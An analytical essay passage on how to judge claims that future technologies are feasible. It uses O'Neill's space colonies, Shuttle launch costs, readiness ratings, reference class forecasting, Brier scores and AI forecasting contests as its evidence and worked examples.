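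The physicist Gerard O'Neill, whose forecasts Luu reviewed, used the phrase more loosely. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he called his plan for a space colony "an existence proof of feasibility". He meant that one workable plan with realistic costs is enough to show that such plans exist. He deserves credit for giving a price, which few space enthusiasts did, but a plan on paper proves feasibility only if its figures are right.

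The first colony would be a pair of cylinders, each a kilometre long and 200 metres across. They would rotate once every 21 seconds, giving the 10,000 people living on the inner surface almost their normal weight. The colony would orbit near L5, a point equally far from the Moon and the Earth, where objects can stay in a stable orbit. Its mass would be 500,000 tonnes, but 98% of that would come from the Moon, where an electromagnetic track would throw a nine-kilogram load into space every second.

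Rockets would therefore need to bring only 10,000 tonnes from Earth, at $425 a pound in 1972 dollars. O'Neill put the total cost at $30.7 billion, slightly less than Apollo, and the earliest date at 1988. Each colony would then help build larger ones, and by 2008 a single colony might hold millions of people. O'Neill (1976) wrote in *Space Colonies* that the colonists would pay for all this by building satellites that collect solar power and send it to Earth.

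NASA examined O'Neill's idea for a space colony in the summer of 1975. *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter of the resulting study, gives a schedule of 22 years and a cost of $190.8 billion in 1975 dollars, nearly five times O'Neill's figure after inflation. Transport accounts for $114.3 billion of that cost. One reason for the higher estimate was radiation shielding. O'Neill had written that a colony's air, soil and steel would stop cosmic rays, but NASA's design has a separate shield of 10 million tonnes, twenty times the mass of his entire first colony.

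### Forty-eight flights a year

These transport costs depended on the Space Shuttle, which NASA was then developing, or on larger rockets based on it. In the early 1970s NASA spoke of 48 flights a year, each at a marginal cost of about $15 million, according to Michigan Public's *shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). Colony designers accepted such figures. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT design from 1976, uses a plan for 582 Shuttle flights between 1980 and 1990, but the Shuttle made fewer than 40 in that period.

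Pielke (2011) calculated in *Space Shuttle Costs* that the United States had spent more than $192 billion, in 2010 dollars, on 131 shuttle flights by the end of 2010. Excluding the years of development, each flight cost about $1.2 billion, or $40,000 per kilogram with a full load of 30 tonnes. NASA's colony study had assumed $440 per kilogram in 1975 dollars, so the actual cost was more than twenty times higher after adjusting for inflation.

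The low flight rate explains most of the overrun. A launch programme has to pay its engineers and maintain its buildings however often it flies. From 1991 to 2010 the Shuttle cost about $4.7 billion a year and flew 4.7 times a year, or about $1 billion a flight. If the same money had paid for 48 flights a year, each would have cost just under $100 million, not far from the original promise of roughly $65 million in 2010 dollars ($15 million before inflation). Flying that often would have needed a bigger budget, but the comparison shows how much the price of a flight depended on the flight rate. Engineers had hoped to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight in about two weeks, but it took them months, partly because they had to inspect thousands of heat-resistant tiles.

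The colony plans could not have worked with such delays. In *Habitat and Logistic Support Requirements*, Vajk, Engel and Shettler expected 30 Shuttle launches every six months from about 1985, though they called their dates hypothetical. Their lunar base alone needed 89 Shuttle loads, which they planned to launch in a year and a half. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, its busiest year. At that rate, the 89 loads would have taken ten years. The Space Review's *Revisiting Island One* calculates that O'Neill's later plan, which relied on 10 to 20 large launch vehicles, would have needed 150 to 200 if each had flown only as often as a real Shuttle.

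O'Neill did adapt to the launch limits of the time. In 1978 he published a plan to start manufacturing in space within them, according to the newsletter of the Space Studies Institute, which he founded (SSI, 1995). But he remained optimistic about rockets, and in 1981, according to Luu, he wrote that a modest fleet of 1990s vehicles could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back.

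### Launch costs in 2026

Launching has since become much cheaper. *From Sputnik to starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) covers more than 4,400 launches. According to Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026), the study found that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit, in 2024 dollars, fell from an average of $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. But the cost stopped falling after Apollo, just when O'Neill needed it to fall quickly, and didn't start falling again until the early 1990s.

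Many customers pay more than this average. *Space Postman and ATLAS* (2026) gives a price of about $7,000 a kilogram for small satellites that share a rocket. Lower launch costs also don't always lead to lower prices. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026), SpaceX reportedly spends $15 million to launch a reusable Falcon 9, but lists the flight at $74 million, up from $67 million in 2022.

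Terzi and Nicoli expect the average launch cost to fall to $273 by 2040, according to the University of Cambridge's *space cargo costs set to plummet* (2026). They found that the cost fell by 21.2% for each doubling of the total mass ever launched, or by about 44% if they counted only the years since 1989. At the slower rate, reaching $273 would take eleven doublings, or launching about 2,000 times everything launched so far. At the faster rate it would take fewer than five, so the forecast is reasonable only if the recent rate lasts.

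A lot depends on SpaceX's Starship, a much larger rocket that the company wants to make fully reusable. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) notes that SpaceX still has to show the rocket can fly again quickly. *SpaceX’s Starship Soars Into Orbit After Booster Explosion* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a Starship delivered 26 satellites in November, but its booster exploded.

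Starship also needs enough customers to fly often, as the Shuttle did, because frequent flights make each launch cheaper. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), a proposal for data centres in orbit, calls launches at $200 a kilogram plausible by the mid-2030s, but unlikely unless large commercial projects other than SpaceX's own create the demand.

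### What cheap rockets leave undone

O'Neill assumed a price of $425 a pound for delivery to L5, or about $7,000 a kilogram in 2024 dollars. NASA's study estimated that each tonne delivered there would require launching about four tonnes to low orbit. At the 2025 average launch price, delivery to L5 would cost about $15,500 a kilogram. That is roughly twice what O'Neill assumed, so although the Shuttle's flight rate is a good explanation for why his colony didn't exist in 1988, it doesn't explain well why nobody has started building it in 2026.

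*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate how much a project saves when launches get cheaper, based on launch's share of the total cost. A tenfold cut in launch prices saves 72% of the total if launches make up 80% of it, but only 18% if they make up 20%. In NASA's design, even free transport would have left about $45 billion in research, development and production costs, or about $260 billion in 2024 dollars.

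We still lack a route from present tools to O'Neill's design. His design needed almost half a million tonnes of lunar material, and all missions together have brought back less than 400 kilograms. Researchers demonstrated a small version of his electromagnetic launcher in the 1970s, but nobody has operated one on the Moon or built a plant in space that turns lunar soil into metal and glass.

The parts also have to work together. People know how to grow wheat, purify water and keep the air in a spacecraft fit to breathe, but NASA's study warned that scientists didn't understand the microbes in a closed ecosystem well enough. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a huge glasshouse in Arizona with its own farm and forest. Over sixteen months the oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump more in. Although the soil, concrete and plants each behaved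 normally, microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen.

Better theories and AI can reduce the number of experiments people need, but some experiments also can't be sped up. NASA's study allowed about five years for research on Earth and three to five for tests in orbit. No space station has yet rotated to give its crew artificial gravity, and finding out whether children grow up healthy on a rotating station would take about twenty years.

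Regulation can shrink a market even when a machine works. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which largely limited Concorde to ocean routes. Solar power satellites would need radio frequencies and large receiving stations near the people who use the electricity, which would give many governments a say.

The colony also needed someone to buy its electricity. NASA's study assumed the market would grow by 5% a year, but American electricity use has grown by less than 2% a year since 1975. Even on the study's own assumptions, with future costs and benefits discounted at 10% a year, the benefits exceeded the costs by only 2%, so a cost overrun of more than 2% would have turned the project into a loss.

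### Multiplying steps and counting routes

O'Neill ended his 1974 article by recalling his excitement as "each serious problem" seemed to yield to a solution. Many feasibility arguments persuade people in this way, but a project can be unlikely to succeed even if each step, checked on its own, is likely to. If a project needs ten independent steps, and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

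Doubters often stop at that figure, even though there may be other ways to reach the same goal. If there are four independent routes, each with a 35% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.65^4, or about 18%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 82%.

Cortese partly recognizes this. His optimism doesn't extend to claims that specify how people will do something, because technology usually succeeds by finding a new method. This exception covers more forecasts than he seems to intend. "Machines will think" could come true by any method, but forecasts of brain emulation and Drexler's assembler specify the method, so they wouldn't come true if a different one succeeded.

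Real steps and routes are rarely independent. Steps often succeed together because they share a cause, such as generous funding. Suppose there is a 50% chance of good funding, and each of the ten steps has a 99% chance of success with it and an 81% chance without it. Each step still has a 90% chance on average, but the chance that all ten succeed is 51%, compared with 35% if the steps were independent. Similarly, with the Mathematical Olympiad, better language models removed several obstacles that forecasters had thought of as separate.

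Routes often fail together because they depend on the same thing. If all four routes need a component that has a 50% chance of arriving, and each route has a 70% chance of working once it does, then each has a 35% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 50%, compared with 82% if four routes with the same 35% chance were independent. The 1970s colony plans of O'Neill, NASA, the MIT team and Vajk's group had this weakness. The four designs were different, but all relied on the Shuttle or its technology, so someone who counted them as four independent chances would have been far too confident.

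Both calculations are also easy to misuse. A doubter who divides the same project into twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of success, gets a 12% chance overall, although the project is no harder. If a step is split in two, each half should get a higher probability than the whole step had, and each probability should assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An optimist can inflate the result by counting four versions of one idea as four separate routes.

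### "If and then"

These calculations at least require someone to put a number on each uncertain step. Nordmann's main complaint is that people who discuss future technology ignore the uncertainty altogether. What he calls an "if and then" argument starts by suggesting that a technology might be possible and then describes a consequence that demands attention now, by which point the reader has forgotten that the technology was only a possibility.

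One of Nordmann's examples is de Grey's campaign against ageing. If people could abolish ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann objects when this becomes a claim that anyone who doubts the research is already an accomplice to murder. He also quotes a *Guardian* article about a forecast that within thirty years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants. The article called this forecast conservative because other people were predicting more. It cited no medical researchers.

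Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He thinks ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on implausible futures while current technologies need attention. He also argues that people today have no basis for judging beings whose nature and values differ from ours. That may be true of some questions about enhanced minds, but people can object to being killed by a machine without understanding its values.

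The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that people should prepare even for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people is, on average, as bad as ten million certain deaths. Ord makes a similar argument about scientists who dismiss dangerous technologies. People can prepare for something without predicting it, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Roache's reply therefore answers the objection that such concern is wasted, provided that people remember the outcome may not happen.

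But her argument depends on a probability, and "no law forbids it" shows only that the probability may be above zero. Someone who gave a 1% chance to each of 300 imaginable catastrophes would expect three of them to happen. Preparation also takes money and attention, and it may achieve little before anyone knows what the technology will look like. The same reasoning applies to hopes. A small chance of ending ageing can justify paying for research, but not telling people that the research will work.

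Nordmann's own examples have had mixed results. One came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. Paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. The minutes suggested that they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann denied that any existing trend would lead to that speed. In 2023 two teams in California turned patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The date in the minutes was too early, but Nordmann was too dismissive of the trend. He had better grounds for doubting that machines would soon read thoughts, since these implants pick up the brain's commands to the muscles used in speech.

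He also criticised Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption", so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines might arrive within fifty years. Nordmann answered that failing to prove something impossible is not a reason to take it seriously. AI's progress since then has made Bostrom's advice look much wiser than Nordmann's. But another of Nordmann's targets argued in the same way that people should prepare for global abundance in case molecular manufacturing arrived within 20 to 50 years. Almost twenty years later, AI is an urgent concern and molecular manufacturing is not, and a reader in 2007 could not have predicted that difference from the form of the two arguments.

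## Tests for separating sound from unsound feasibility claims

Since the form of an argument doesn't show whether a feasibility claim is sound, anyone judging one has to examine its content. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Restate the claim with a date, something to measure and a threshold.
2. Check it against physical limits.
3. List the parts it depends on and rate how ready each one is.
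4. Choose a base rate from similar past cases.
5. Name early milestones, and write down in advance how much each would change the forecast.
6. Record a probability, and score it when the date arrives.

Researchers have tested readiness ratings and base rates on real projects. There is less evidence for the other steps, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

### Restating the claim

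A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to grade, because anyone can compare it with the true figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988 is much harder to grade, because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Both examples come from an Open Philanthropy essay, which suggests that when a claim can't be expressed as a number, the forecaster can name a person to judge the outcome, though this is often expensive.

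Doubters' claims should be tested the same way. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof rules out almost nothing, because it doesn't prevent a program from outperforming every person in every situation people will ever meet.

Restating a claim makes it possible to grade and often shows that it was weaker than it sounded, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

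### Putting a number on a physical limit

A physical check is most useful when it produces a number. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The most detailed brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap needs 10^43 operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, the computer would use at least 3 × 10^22 watts, more than a billion times the power humanity uses now. So their extrapolated date of 2111 for an affordable computer of this speed can't be right for any ordinary design.

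One of the simpler emulations in the roadmap needs 10^18 operations per second, for which Landauer's limit sets a minimum power of only three thousandths of a watt. The limit therefore rules out one version of the claim but not the other. A computer that never erased information could also, in principle, avoid the limit. Newcomb and Rutherford went wrong by treating a limit on one design as a limit on the goal.

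### The 2014 scheme for AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types:

- **Timelines and outcomes** give a date or a result, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- **Scenarios** state what will follow if something else happens, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap to copy.
- **Plans** state that people will reach a goal if they follow a certain method, such as building AI by scanning and simulating a brain.
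- **Issues and metastatements** concern problems with some or all approaches to AI, or the field as a whole. The claim that AI is impossible belongs here.

They then ask what supports the prediction, and distinguish six kinds of support:

| Support | How it works |
|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from what produces it, as in physics |
| Non-causal model | Extends a pattern without explaining it, as Moore's law does |
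| Outside view | Groups the case with others and expects a similar result |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from concepts, often to show that something is impossible |
| Expert judgement | Relies on a specialist's sense of the field |
| Non-expert judgement | Relies on the opinion of someone from outside it |

Most predictions combine several of these. The next task is to find their hidden assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing unexplained patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They think Moore's law passes, at least while technological civilisation lasts, but that Kurzweil's broader law, which covers the evolution of life as well as technology, fails because a meteor or a worse Black Death could have shifted its dates a great deal. The test exposes assumptions well, but it relies on the user's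 imagination, since nobody can rerun history.

One test for a prediction that rests on expert judgement is whether the task is one that experts do well. Experts do best when they repeat a task, get quick feedback (which AI forecasters lack) and can divide the problem into parts. Another test is whether the goal needs "grind", meaning hard work on a known path, or "insight", meaning new ideas. People can often schedule grind but seldom insight.

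The tests did badly on two of the paper's own case studies. In 1955 four researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten people would try to make significant progress on problems such as getting machines to use language. They included leading experts with practical experience of computers, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the specialists. The Dartmouth proposal does better on the tests, but Dreyfus made better predictions about the following decades. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that their tests provide only weak evidence. They looked at just five famous cases, so they couldn't estimate how often the tests would succeed.

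The scheme is more useful for separating the well-supported parts of a claim from the rest, such as a machine's design from its date.

### What readiness ratings predict

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, has formalised readiness rating in its *TRA Guide*. Under the guide, an independent team identifies the critical technologies, which are those the project needs and that are new or used in a new way. The team rates each one on test evidence, and the final report includes any objections from the project's managers.

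These ratings do predict delay. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes:

| TRL at the start | Average overrun of the schedule |
|---|---|
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 7 | 19% |
| 8 | 7% |

The curve they fitted to these averages is

average overrun = 8.29·e^(−0.56·TRL)

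so each extra level reduces the expected overrun by about 43%. With only about six programmes at each level, the exact figures aren't reliable. Individual results also varied widely. At every level at least one programme finished almost on time, while the worst overruns were roughly two and a half times the average. And a programme needs a final duration to be counted, so the averages leave out any that never finished.

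GAO cites the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a set of 14 weapon systems joined by a network, as an example of a programme that never finished. After five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. The programme ended in 2011.

Readiness ratings are a poorer guide to cost than to delay. GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 study of 23 technologies, found that products did better when their technologies were mature at the start. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its cost doubled, though GAO notes that changes in funding and scope also contributed. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that immature technology was linked to delays in weapon systems but not to rising costs, while an unfinished design was linked to both. Koschnick, Plack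 and White found that military research programmes with mature technologies had more cost growth but less delay.

*Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that the steps between levels also differ in size and vary from one technology to another. A project that has gone from level 1 to level 5 may have done half the work or a hundredth of it.

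In *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, Kamp and Malalla (2019) studied 48 American weapon programmes and concluded that failure to keep to a schedule is a sign of immature technology. Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity moved 21 years later in 24 years, which is a bad sign if this finding also holds outside weapons.

### Choosing a base rate

Reference class forecasting applies base rates to large projects. Planners collect similar completed projects, look at how far each one exceeded its estimate, and decide where in that range the new project belongs. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it because planners tend to concentrate on a project's details and neglect how similar ones turned out.

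Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the average cost overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. The comparison is rough because the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review of different projects. But American projects planned without the method were also worse at staying within budget than the British ones.

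Much of this improvement probably came from larger budgets. Suppose planners estimate £100 million for a railway that will cost £138 million. If they raise the budget to £131 million because similar railways ran over, the overrun falls from 38% to about 5%, although the railway costs the same. This is still a success for forecasting, since the estimate is now nearly right. However, Park notes a risk that managers who have extra money will spend it.

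Most other studies are also favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found several direct comparisons in which the method beat conventional estimates. For one set of Turkish building projects, it was the most accurate method early on, but other statistical methods were more accurate once the design was finished. In Iceland it offered no clear benefit, perhaps because road and rail estimates there were already good. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes an outright failure in Denmark, where planners used the method for a 23.6-billion-kroner railway-signalling project that still missed its objectives.

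The result depends heavily on which projects count as similar. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, average cost overruns are about 40% for railways and 157% for the Olympic Games. A planner who wants a low estimate can choose a group of projects with small overruns. The National Research Council describes a method that limits this freedom, in which at least five experts list past cases and rate how closely each resembles the new one. A rule fixed in advance then converts their ratings into a forecast.

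These studies cover railways, buildings and other things people already knew how to build. They are good evidence that base rates improve cost estimates, but weak evidence about how to judge a machine that nobody has built.

### Milestones that would change the forecast

A milestone is informative only if it is more likely to be reached when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of existing by 2040. She thinks a certain laboratory result has an 80% chance of appearing by 2030 if the technology is on course, and a 20% chance if it isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the result appears, she multiplies the odds by 80/20, which gives 4 to 4, or 50%. If it doesn't, she multiplies them by 20/80, which gives 1 to 16, or about 6%.

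Writing these numbers down in advance keeps her from counting every success as proof and every failure as a delay. But the numbers are guesses, and there is little direct evidence that choosing milestones makes forecasts decades ahead more accurate.

### An assembler by 2016, judged in 1986

Testing the procedure on old claims can show where it goes wrong, provided that hindsight doesn't influence the judgment. People who know an outcome find it obvious, and even misremember having predicted it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise judging an old claim only on what was known at the time. The two claims here are a known failure and a known success, so they can illustrate the procedure but can't show how often it works.

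In 1986 Drexler set no firm date for the assembler, but he estimated that machines able to repair frozen patients, which would require assemblers, would take thirty years at the earliest. To make the claim gradable, we can restate it as a prediction that by the end of 2016 somebody will have built a programmable machine of molecular size that can make a range of products, including a copy of itself.

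The physical check would have been encouraging, since cells already copied themselves and no known physical law forbade Drexler's version. Under the 2014 scheme, his plan was based on a causal model, but he chose the date using his own judgement.

The readiness list would have looked much worse. Nobody had designed a protein machine, built a molecular arm or moved a single atom to a chosen place. Most parts were at TRL 2, a concept without experimental proof. The NASA data don't go that low, but extending the fitted curve to TRL 2 gives an average overrun of 270%, which would turn 30 years into 111. That estimate is unreliable, but the lack of any data for such immature technology was already a reason to doubt the date.

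A base rate was hard to find, but a forecaster in 1986 might have considered four earlier ideas. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s, and nobody built a comparable machine until the 1940s. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described a rocket for space travel in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik. Fusion power had been a goal since the early 1950s and still didn't exist. Szilard's chain reaction took nine years. Only one of the four arrived within thirty years, and such examples come to mind partly because most of them eventually succeeded. Considering all this, the forecaster might have put the chance at 5%.

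Milestones could have misled that forecaster. In 1989 Don Eigler at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange xenon atoms into the company's initials, and protein designers later had their own successes. Anyone who had chosen "move a single atom" or "design a new protein" as a milestone would have raised the forecast, although neither result came close to a machine that builds things. A better milestone would have been something harder, such as a molecular tool that can reload itself and repeat its task.

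### An Olympiad gold by 2025, judged in 2022

The second claim is that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the mark needed for gold. Neither solved the hardest problem, so the claim would have been wrong if it had been worded as "solve the hardest problem at the Olympiad."

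Physical limits did not rule out a gold medal, since teenagers win them every year. The readiness list was more promising than Drexler's. In February 2022 OpenAI announced that a program had solved two problems adapted from past Olympiads, and that June the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped to 50%. But a working demonstration on a few problems is perhaps TRL 3 or 4. For a three-year plan to win gold, the 78% overrun for NASA programmes at level 4 would have put the medal in late 2027. That estimate would have been too late, because developers can revise and retest a program far faster than engineers can rebuild a spacecraft.

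The base rate depended on which past predictions the forecaster counted. Most predictions about AI since the 1950s had been much too early. But in 2014 the programmer Rémi Coulom guessed that computers needed another ten years to beat the best Go players, and one did so in 2016. A forecaster would have given the medal a low probability based on the whole history of AI and a higher one based on the previous ten years.

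The distinction between grind and insight would also have been misleading about Olympiad problems. They seem to demand new ideas, so the distinction suggests that nobody could predict when AI would solve them. But developers succeeded largely by training general models with more computing power and better feedback.

Forecasts recorded at the time are the best protection against hindsight. In February 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave gold about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The superforecasters in that year's tournament gave it 2.3%. Someone who followed the six steps might have said 15%, which is three times the figure for the assembler but still means that gold was unlikely.

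The right milestone could have helped forecasters predict when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024, a year before AI reached that level, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. But a forecaster whose milestone was a bronze medal by the end of 2023 would have seen no AI win one, and would have lowered the estimated chance of gold only months before DeepMind's result.

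### Scoring the optimist and the doubter

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. The table scores four people on the two claims, including an optimist who always says 90% and a doubter who always says 5%.

| Forecaster | Assembler by 2016 (didn't happen) | Olympiad gold by 2025 (happened) | Average |
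|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, 90% on both | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Doubter, 5% on both | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.45 |
| Six steps, 5% and 15% | 0.0025 | 0.7225 | 0.36 |
| Even odds on both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The optimist and the doubter do about equally badly. Following the six steps improves on both, but saying "fifty-fifty" does better still.

This ranking depends on having picked one success and one failure. If only one in ten ambitious claims comes true, the optimist's average worsens to 0.73, the doubter's improves to 0.09, and a forecast of even odds still scores 0.25. The optimist beats the doubter only if more than 47.5% of the claims come true. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only for a set of claims chosen without regard to outcome and large enough for luck to even out.

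### Forecasts that come due too late

Claims about 2060 can't be scored until 2060, so researchers have looked for short-term results that could show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The best-known attempt, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, has produced no such guide so far, which means that picking the best short-term forecasters wouldn't have settled the participants' disagreement about long-term risks. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-range questions, but nobody yet knows the answers to those.

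The median forecast of the tournament's participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat a simple extension of the current trend.

A few studies have tested long-range forecasts. In one, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts about world politics in the 1980s, with some questions reaching 25 years ahead. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists had, but were no better at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range skill may therefore depend on the subject, so it is risky to assume that someone who forecasts politics well will also forecast technology well.

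AI systems now make forecasts too. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. These forecasts are consistent, but all three could share the same error if they rely on the same evidence.

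The best AI systems have caught up with the best people at forecasting short-term questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer contest. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A separate Metaculus comparison, described in Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), ended in a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The tie is so far consistent with the prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections,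 because so much depends on chance.

None of these contests tests forecasts of events decades away. Astral Codex Ten describes asking two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what the systems forecast well. That may be right, but people can dismiss any unwelcome forecast in the same way.

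AI could eventually make a fairer test possible. Developers could train a model only on text written before 1986, ask it about assemblers and hundreds of other proposed technologies, and score the answers immediately. They would have to keep later text out of the training data and choose the questions without regard to how the technologies turned out. Today's leading models are unsuitable for this test because their training data includes later text that reveals the outcomes.
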